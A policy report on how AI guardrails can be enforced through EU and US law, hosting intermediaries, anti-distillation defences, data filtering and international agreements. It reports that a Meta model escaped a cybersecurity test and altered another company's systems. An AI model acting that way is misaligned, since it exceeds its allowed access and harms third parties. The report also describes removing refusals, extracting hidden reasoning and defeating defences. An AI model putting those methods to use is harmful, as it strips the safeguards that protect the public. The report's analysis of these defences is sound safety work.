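The European Commission did not want to burden every company that adapts a model. Under its guidelines, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk and they can't find out how much computing it took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

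Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than the threshold. A budget of $3,000, in line with the House Homeland Security Committee's estimate for GLM-5.3, would rent an Nvidia H100 chip for 1,500 hours at $2 an hour. That is enough for roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, and the threshold is about 1,500 times higher. A company that trained an existing open-weight model on Claude's answers would probably also stay below the threshold.

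But the compute rule is only an indicator. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that the main test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a model that can help with cyberattacks arguably changes its systemic risk. Whoever removed them would then owe all the systemic-risk duties for the new version. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say. Regulators would also have to find the person, who might be known only by a username.

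### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes its escalating powers. The office can demand documents, then evaluate a model, with access to source code if necessary. It can order the provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

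The "AI omnibus", a package of amendments, did not change these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That gives extra time to DeepSeek's original R1 and Kimi K2, but not to Kimi K3.

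Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not name the recipients but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the Commission wanted to know how labs prevent theft of their models and monitor the models' use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, particularly those that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions.

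Some Chinese labs may well be among those 30. Before enforcement began, 88 percent of Chinese open models were accessible in the EU, but only 12 percent disclosed basic training data, according to the website EuroProspects. But the only non-European developers that the Commission has publicly said it is questioning about safety incidents are American. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details in November. By then it had not announced a fine or a recall under these rules, although a spokesman had warned in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

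The office may struggle to do more. Its unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff in July, and it had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos. Testing K3 should be easier in one respect, because the office can download the weights without asking Moonshot. A recall would be much harder, because other people would still have their copies even if Moonshot deleted its download page and stopped serving European customers.

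The threat of a fine also varies between labs. Alibaba had a turnover of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, so a fine of 3 percent would be about $4 billion, and it has a European cloud business to protect. A smaller lab that gives its weights away and has no European assets could ignore a fine of €15 million, but it would give up any chance of doing business in Europe.

### American state laws

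American states require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report on each new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and assess catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not exempt foreign or open-weight developers, but many Chinese labs probably fall below one or both thresholds. The law also lets each developer decide which guardrails are enough.

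The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. This clause addressed the weakness of compute thresholds by classifying a copy according to the model it was distilled from, though a regulator would still have needed to prove the distillation. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

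### From download to product

Suppose a European software company wants to use Kimi K3 in an assistant for its customers. The model may reach those customers from Moonshot through a repository that stores the weights, a cloud host that runs them, a router that directs requests to hosts, and the software company itself. Each could refuse to handle an unsafe model, and some could add filters.

| Company | What it can see | Main duties concerning the model |
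|---|---|---|
| Repository | Files, uploaders and download counts, but no prompts | Not a provider under the EU guidelines just for storing the model |
| Cloud host | Prompts and replies if it runs the model as a service; much less if it only rents out chips | Generally not a provider if it offers another company's model unchanged |
| Router | Prompts and replies as they pass through | Generally the same as for a host |
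| Product maker | Its own users' requests | In the EU, must tell users they are dealing with AI; becomes a provider if it changes the model enough |

Hugging Face, the main repository, scans uploads for malware and sometimes removes a model. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board. But it still hosts many models whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals. It could take those down or ask people to identify themselves before downloading, but neither step would let it see what people do with weights they have already downloaded.

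A host that runs K3 as a service is much better placed to enforce guardrails because it can filter every request and ban users, much as Anthropic does with Claude. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just loading them requires at least 12 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore have to go through a host, which gives hosts extra influence. This doesn't hold for smaller models, some of which run on a laptop.

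The big American hosts seem to do little safety testing of Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the only time a major provider publicly said it had tested one was when Microsoft announced it had tested DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves safety evaluation to the customer. Amazon and Google have made no public claim to have tested a Chinese model, though they may do so privately. A host can also run general abuse filters on a model it hasn't tested.

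K3's licence could change this, because it gives Moonshot a say over hosts. Its $20 million threshold covers almost every cloud platform that resells models, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Moonshot could use the required agreements to make hosts run cyber and biology filters, which would be one way to keep guardrails on a model whose weights are published. The agreements are private, so outsiders can't tell whether it does. Databricks, an American host, does protect Moonshot's business in its customer terms, which forbid distilling Kimi models into competing ones, the practice Moonshot is accused of. According to TechInformed, the licence's hosting and branding conditions do not apply to internal use, so a company that runs K3 only for its own staff needs no agreement.

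Routers such as OpenRouter offer many models through a single interface, often with several hosts for the same weights. This makes it harder for one careful host to have much effect, because if that host blocks a request, the customer can choose another. The router could filter all requests itself, but it would risk losing customers to a router that didn't. A law requiring all hosts and routers to filter requests would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies in the same jurisdiction.

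The product maker knows best what its assistant is for. A travel company can block everything unrelated to travel, which will also stop most questions about viruses. But its own interests don't cover every danger. It will worry more about a chatbot that insults customers or leaks their data than about whether the model could help with an attack on someone else. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a channel for downstream companies, through which a product maker in the EU can complain to the AI Office if the lab has not supplied the information that the Act requires.

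### What American companies are using

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) gives the results of an investigation that began in April and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

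Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

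A lab in China can supply a model to a large American business without a contract, a payment or any contact. Neither side can then use a commercial relationship to demand guardrails, and officials who look only at spending will miss most of the use. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking against the three companies in the parts of the House report it reviewed. The committees also accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

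The chairs compare the trend to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their 12 recommendations. The chairs want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, support American open-weight alternatives, and keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. This would help with guardrails, because a buyer can't ask about a model's safety tests without knowing which model it is. The chairs have limited influence over what happens next, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

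### Buying rules and tests

Some government buyers already exclude certain Chinese models. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and the defence law passed that December required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI out of its systems. These bans depend on who made the model, so DeepSeek could not win these customers back by adding guardrails. A buying rule based on safety test results would give labs a reason to improve their guardrails.

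An article in Just Security proposes a way to create such a rule. NIST would write standards covering hidden backdoors, political alignment with a foreign adversary, and resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and federal contracts could later make them compulsory. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defence contracts in this way. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing by CAISI.

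The Commerce Department could then bar American companies from hosting models that failed. It has used the same legal authority to prohibit Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software and Chinese technology in connected cars. This would press labs to add guardrails more directly than the sanctions aimed at copying, because hosts would lose access to a model if it were unsafe. Including political alignment in the standard is a weakness, because a lab could fix every dangerous behaviour and still fail over its model's answers about Taiwan. That would make the standard look like trade protection.

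The Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, and cites Meta as an example of the resulting gap. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped from a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which could exempt it from a review that a closed version would face.

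Critics say that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its guardrails. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove guardrails from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave them out. To answer the critics fully, testers would also have to measure what the open model can do with its refusals removed. A bad result would be grounds for keeping the model off commercial hosts.

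### The case for leaving open models alone

Cost is the most practical objection. The company Lindy cut its AI running costs by about 95 percent when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the House inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The House committees concede much of the economic point, having found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

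A ban would also help the companies that sell closed models, some of which are lobbying over these rules. Small firms would have fewer suppliers and less bargaining power. Testing requirements can have a similar effect if only large labs can afford them, although smaller labs would avoid most of that cost if the government tested the models itself.

Europeans have a further reason to value open weights. When American export restrictions took Fable 5 offline in June, European companies saw how quickly they could lose a foreign service. They can't lose a model on their own servers this way, which also means it can't be recalled.

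These objections count heavily against banning Chinese models and much less against requiring hosts to filter them. Anthropic's classifiers rarely interrupted Fable's users, which suggests that well-designed filters can avoid bothering most customers. Security researchers would be the main exception, but hosts could verify them and give them wider access.

### Users that no market rule reaches

All these measures work on people who want to do business legally. Someone who already has the weights and runs them on private machines has no host to filter requests, no customers to lose and no reason to comply with the AI Act. Renting chips from a cloud company changes little if the company can't see the prompts.

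In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A host might have noticed and stopped the attack if the attacker used the model as an online service. If the attacker ran downloaded weights, no European duty, federal buying rule or list of ingredients would have made a difference.

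## Can technical measures protect guardrails where no one enforces them?

Technical measures can affect users whom no law or market rule reaches, but only if the developer puts them in place before the capabilities are copied. Developers have three main options. They can make a model's answers less useful to copiers, keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the public, or train the model so that its weights lack those capabilities. All three can limit what a copy can do, but none can make a separately trained student model refuse a request.

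### Detecting copiers

Anthropic looks for unusual patterns in account data and tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation, so that it can act against the whole campaign. It also runs classifiers that detect attempts to extract training data, and can demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to belong to resellers or to users in unsupported countries. In their joint advisory, NSA, CISA and the FBI suggest further warning signs, such as a new account that immediately reaches its usage limit. They also urge companies to compare records, because the accused labs spread their requests over several providers.

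A ban costs a well-supplied copier little. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Detectors also flag honest customers by mistake. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to copiers, and its detector catches 95 percent of the copiers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever copiers are rare. For a wrongly flagged customer, an identity check is fairly mild, since most honest customers can pass it, while a ban or a secretly worsened answer is much harsher.

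### Hiding the reasoning

Developers hide their models' reasoning because it is good training material. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues measured how good it is in *The Distillation Game* (2026) by training a small Llama model, with 3 billion weights, on solutions from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

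| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on the traces raised the student's GSM8K score by about 50 points more than training on the answers alone, but on MATH the difference was only 1 to 5 points. The student's starting score of under 1 percent suggests that some of the gain came from learning to set out its working, which it could have learned from many teachers. In the same paper, a student trained on the traces of an open-weight model with only 7 billion weights reached about 57 percent on GSM8K and 15 percent on MATH. The experiment therefore shows that worked steps are valuable, but not that a copier needs a leading American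 model to supply them. The quality of the teacher probably matters more for harder skills.

Anthropic and OpenAI now show customers summaries of their models' reasoning. Student models learn less from summaries, but Allouah and colleagues found that they still gain a meaningful amount. Anthropic also encrypts Claude's full reasoning and, since Fable 5.1, has restricted how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation.

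Copiers have sometimes recovered the hidden text anyway. Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to expose Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. Blocking most methods is therefore not enough if a copier can find one that works and repeat it. Anthropic later reported that extracted reasoning had fallen by 90 to 99 percent, which suggests that it has closed some of these gaps, though it can count only the extraction it detects.

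Hiding a model's reasoning may also do little to protect its programming ability, one of the skills the accused labs wanted most. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of changing a teacher's output before a student trains on it. Removing the reasoning cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 percent but left its programming score intact, probably because a finished program already shows most of the method. However, the programming problems were short, and the student could already solve about nine in ten of them. Hiding the reasoning might matter more for a long task, where the finished code doesn't show how the model found a fault.

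Customers also lose the ability to check how the model reached its answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) presents an extreme case, a method that rewrites the reasoning before anyone sees it. Allouah and colleagues say the method reportedly cut a student model's GSM8K score from 57.7 to 8.6 percent while slightly improving the teacher's. They examined the published data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two, so the method worked largely by deleting the reasoning.

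### Altering the answers

A developer can instead leave the reasoning visible but make it harder to learn from. Allouah and colleagues analyse this as a game between the developer and the copier, where *v* is how much an answer would help the copier's student model. The developer's best strategy is to multiply the probability of each answer by e^(−λ*v*), where a larger λ means a stronger defence. The copier's best reply is to give each answer it receives a training weight proportional to e^(η*v*), where a larger η means a stronger preference for useful answers.

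These two adjustments cancel out if both sides measure *v* correctly and η equals λ. In practice, both sides have to estimate *v*, and the copier has only a limited sample of answers, so the defence still has some effect. Most published tests of these defences have assumed that the copier makes the mistake of training on every answer equally.

The researchers compared two defences. Antidistillation sampling (ADS), from earlier work, uses a small stand-in student to estimate which words would help a copier most, and steers the teacher away from them. Their own cheaper method, Product-of-Experts (PoE), mixes the teacher's word probabilities with the stand-in's:

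*P*(token) ∝ *T*(token)^(1−γ) × *S*(token)^γ

Here *T* is the teacher's probability, *S* the stand-in's, and γ the strength of the defence. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the better one a 90 percent chance while the stand-in gives it 30 percent. With γ at 0.65, the value used in the GSM8K test, the chance of the better token falls to about 55 percent. The teacher thus loses some of its advantage where it outperforms the stand-in.

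| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student that weights answers equally | Student that favours useful answers | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defence | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH, no defence | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH, ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH, PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

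ADS looks very effective against a careless copier on GSM8K, lowering the student's accuracy by 23 points and the teacher's by only 5. Against a more careful copier, it lowers both by about 5 points, so honest customers lose about as much accuracy as the copier does, and the developer needs almost three times as long to generate each answer. PoE does a little better and leaves the reasoning easier to follow.

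*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) also tested ADS and reached a similar conclusion in a different way. At the mildest settings, routine data cleaning and about twice as many queries restored nearly all of the student's lost accuracy. Libon and colleagues point out that honest customers who get a wrong answer will ask again, and a copier can do the same. A defence that makes answers less reliable for everyone therefore raises the copier's costs only by raising everyone else's. The researchers also warn that governments and companies may stop looking for better protection if they trust a defence that has been tested only against weak attackers.

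Cruder changes did even less to prevent copying in Jiang's tests. A student model trained on heavily paraphrased answers scored 69.4 percent in mathematics, slightly more than one trained on the originals. Replacing 30 percent of the answers with wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.2 to 7.6 out of 10, but barely affected its mathematics or programming. A service that did this to everyone would also give honest customers wrong answers 30 percent of the time.

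The three American agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected copiers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a defence of this kind. When the system flags a user, it changes the model's internal activity so that the reasoning includes digressions, false starts or dense jargon, and it varies the style between requests. The final answers mostly stay correct. The copier doesn't know about the change, so it keeps paying for poor training data instead of opening new accounts, as it would after a ban.

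Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that someone else has already built a reliable detector. With the error rates in the earlier example, most people receiving the altered reasoning would be honest customers, who wouldn't complain because, like the copiers, they wouldn't know it had been altered. The agencies add that the accused labs already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Developers still use some deception. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed a feature that adds descriptions of nonexistent tools to some sessions.

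Nearly all these experiments used small models and short problems, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against a leading lab's campaign. Even a perfect defence would make the copier's model weaker without making it more cautious.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities back

A copier can't train on a model's answers without access to the model. Anthropic wrote in September that it had observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, which it offers only to approved users. That is encouraging, but Anthropic may have missed some attempts, since a copier using an approved customer's stolen login might look like the customer. Monitoring is easier with fewer users because the developer knows who they are and roughly what work they do.

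Restricted access also helps where a filter can't judge a request from its text. Anthropic describes a researcher in a state-supported programme who used Claude to redesign venom toxins as possible painkillers. The same method could have produced paralysing agents. Anthropic's biology classifier allowed most of the work because the company designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic concluded that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. It sells such access and so gains from that conclusion, but the problem is real because a request for a painkiller and a request for a weapon can contain the same words.

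One developer's restrictions are much less effective when a copier can get the same skill from a less protected model, as in Zhipu's reported switch from Fable to Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model. Suppose company A blocks almost every attempt to copy its model's hacking skills, while company B, whose model is six months behind, blocks few. The copier can still copy B's model, so A's restrictions protect only the skills its model gained in those six months. Tightening them further won't change what the copier can get until B improves its safeguards too.

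Company B also has a commercial reason to wait. Security researchers who find A's filters annoying may become B's customers, and B bears little of the harm if a copier's model later helps an attacker. Part of the gap can also be between one company's models, as with Opus 4.6, which was an older Anthropic model. A developer can close that part on its own by extending its newest safeguards to every model that has the skill, or by retiring the older models.

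A developer that wants both a public and a restricted version of a model could also give them different weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so Fable still has its hacking skills behind the classifiers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to separate such skills during training. The method adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the model learns from them only part of the time. The developer can then remove the module from the public version and keep it for approved users.

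In tests on models with 800 million weights, the method removed knowledge of virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics about as well as training a separate model without the relevant text. It produced five versions from one training run. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, and the tests of whether fine-tuning would bring back the removed knowledge used only about half a million tokens. The method would protect a public version if it were stolen, but a thief who took the complete model would get every module.

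Vetting can put some legitimate researchers at a disadvantage. A national laboratory can easily prove that it does legitimate research, but an independent security researcher or a small university abroad may find this much harder, even if their work is just as useful.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights

Training a finished model to strengthen its refusals offers little protection once someone has its weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They could make every model comply with harmful requests while it kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. They also cite a review which found that a defence's inventors often report that it survives thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but independent testers usually break it within several hundred.

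Developers can instead keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed documents about biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions they then used a small AI classifier to choose which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the models did no worse in unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as the earlier defences withstood.

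A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Another technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, made the models less able to use such passages. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

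*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. Filtering worked better on larger models, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

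The newest method filters out the unwanted knowledge and also trains against it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, first removed medical documents from the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they ran one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. For a model with 113 million weights, the attacker needed three times as much text as with filtering alone. For a model with about a billion weights, the attacker needed 20 times as much, or 2.09 million tokens compared with 0.10 million.

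A 20-fold improvement sounds large, but the absolute cost is still tiny. At six operations per weight per token, the attack takes

6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations,

which is less than a minute's work for one Nvidia H100 chip. This isn't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien's tests, because predicting medical text is an easier target than answering expert questions. After more fine-tuning, Glarou and Jaggi's model was still worse at medical questions than one with filtered documents, but no worse than one with filtered words and phrases.

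Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one fine-tuning run like those in O'Brien's tests would cost about $50, and that undoing the filtering would cost under $100. Their own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences, which are usually small, public and potentially useful for designing pathogens. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights and left out the proteins of viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored this ability. For the largest model, the most expensive fine-tuning they measured cost between $47 and $79.

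The results also show that filtering can be uneven. Predictions worsened mostly for the family of viruses that includes HIV and barely changed for the influenza family. A developer that checked only the average might believe it had removed a danger that was still there. The same predictions can help people design vaccines, so where the filter worked, it also made the model less useful for that purpose.

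These costs rise with the size of the model, and an attacker also needs suitable data and some expertise. Filtering might therefore be a serious obstacle in a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but the models in these experiments were all much smaller. Filtering also works better for specialised facts than for skills. A developer can remove papers on virology and keep the rest of biology, but hacking draws on much of ordinary programming. That may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on hacking tasks fell only modestly when Moonshot removed cyber data.

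### Why a student escapes these limits

If someone steals or downloads a filtered model, it still has the gap in its knowledge, and the new owner has to find the missing material and train the model on it. A student model built by another lab does not have this gap, because that lab chose its own pre-training text.

If Anthropic removed every virology paper from Claude's training data, a copier could still pre-train its own model on those papers, which are mostly public, and then use Claude's answers about mathematics and programming to improve that model's reasoning. The model could then apply that reasoning to virology. This is a serious possibility because Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmless answers can close part of the gap in a dangerous capability. Filtering the original model's training data still removes one source of dangerous answers, which matters most for information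 that is hard to find elsewhere.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies where text or a model came from. In one common design, a secret key marks about half the possible tokens as favoured at each position, and the model picks favoured tokens slightly more often. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would be favoured by chance, and the probability of 130 or more is less than one in 50,000. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may learn the same bias, which the original developer could then detect in its answers.

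A fingerprint identifies a particular copy of a model, which can help a developer trace a leak. A mark that differed between customers could in principle show which customers' accounts had supplied the answers a copier trained on. This would help in court, where the developer has to connect a finished model to particular accounts.

A watermark is limited as evidence of copying. Copiers can try to remove it by paraphrasing or filtering the text, and the trace-rewriting paper reports tests of its watermark against both. The developer may also be innocent, because the student model could have learned the pattern from AI-written text on the public web or from transcripts bought from a reseller. Ngo and Chattopadhyay note that watermarks and fingerprints help with checks after the fact but do not prevent distillation. Carrying Claude's watermark also does not make a model any less likely to answer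 a question about a toxin.

### Weight security and limits in the chips

Preventing theft keeps all of a closed model's guardrails in place. Developers encrypt stored weights, limit which employees can access them and watch for unusual transfers. Some also cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This can be effective because the files are so large. At 100 kilobytes per second, a thief would need about six months to copy a model as large as Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes). The cap would hardly affect distillation, since the answers leave through the ordinary service and text takes up little space.

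Hardware can add some protection. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips support confidential computing, which shields a model from whoever operates the machine and lets a distant party check what software is running there. A developer could use this to place a closed model in a foreign data centre and release the decryption key only if the approved filters were running. This would work only while no unprotected copy of the weights existed elsewhere, so it can't help with a model whose weights are already public.

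Most other technical measures are still proposals. Researchers and some lawmakers have suggested chips that confirm which country they are in, or that stop working unless someone renews a licence. These features would control who can use the chips, but it would be far harder for a chip to check what a model refuses, because it performs the same kind of arithmetic whether or not the model has guardrails. Someone who copies a model could also switch to Chinese chips that lack these controls. Honest buyers would have to accept the risk that a foreign government, or a criminal who learned how, might disable their equipment.

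## Could governments agree to enforce guardrails on one another's models?

The Chinese government can make Chinese labs add guardrails, which an American developer can't do, and the US government has the same power over American labs. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither commitment requires any model to refuse any request.

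An agreement between governments to enforce guardrails on one another's models would need to list the kinds of help models must not give, set a common test, and require each state to enforce the list at home. It would also need a rule for publishing model weights and a response to breaches.

### What the agreement would have to contain

A guardrail against biological weapons would be the easiest for governments to agree on. China and the United States both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from developing such weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. Neither text mentions AI models, but a rule that models must not help users make a pathogen would extend duties that both governments have accepted.

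Help with cyberattacks is much harder to define. Finding a flaw in a bank's software is the first step in either robbing the bank or protecting it, and both countries' armed forces want models that are good at finding such flaws. The list could forbid something narrower, such as attacking a network without its owner's consent, but a model often can't determine who owns the network. China might also want the list to cover subversion, which its chatbot rules already forbid, and the United States would almost certainly refuse.

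The common test needs a pass mark. Suppose the governments decide that a model passes if it complies with fewer than 1 percent of forbidden requests. A model that complied exactly 1 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of refusing 300 requests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 straight refusals are good evidence that a model meets the standard. Showing that it complies less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 straight refusals. Even that may not be enough, because real attackers look for wording that works and reuse it instead of asking at random.

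Somebody also has to write the test questions. If the governments publish them, labs can train their models to pass, and if the governments keep them secret, each side has to trust whoever holds them. For biology tests, the marking scheme is also sensitive, because it shows which details a government's experts consider dangerous.

To enforce the list at home, each state needs a regulator that can stop a release. China's internet regulator already checks chatbots before launch, mostly for political content, and could add new questions to those checks. The United States would need to build more, since its federal safety review is voluntary and apparently leaves out open-weight models. The president could sign an agreement but might still need Congress to make it binding on Meta.

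The rule for open release can't rely on a model's refusals, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. Testers would have to measure what the model can do once they are removed, and the governments would need to agree on a level of danger above which a lab keeps its weights private. A strict rule would restrict China more, because Chinese labs publish many of their strongest models while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. Chinese negotiators would probably want something in return, most obviously access to American chips.

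Penalties can't recover weights that a lab has published, so most of the agreement's requirements would have to apply before publication. For example, UK AISI and CAISI released their findings about Kimi K3's weak cyber guardrails four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights. An agreement could have given the two governments those four days, or preferably a month, to ask for changes, and required Beijing to respond.

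If a lab published a dangerous model anyway, other states could suspend its chip licences or tell their cloud companies to stop hosting the model. They would first have to decide that a breach had happened, and if the United States decided this alone, China would probably see the penalty as another trade measure.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They discussed AI regulation at the first meeting, in Beijing in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The White House's account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers matters as specific as poultry imports but does not mention AI.

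The second meeting, in Washington in September, produced the year's only written commitments on AI between the two countries. Trump had played down expectations, saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The leaders reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The two governments then published separate but nearly identical statements. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents.

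The American statement uses "SI" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two sides probably mean the same thing. A binding agreement would have to define the term, because a lawyer could argue that "SI incident" doesn't cover a modest open-weight model helping someone make a toxin.

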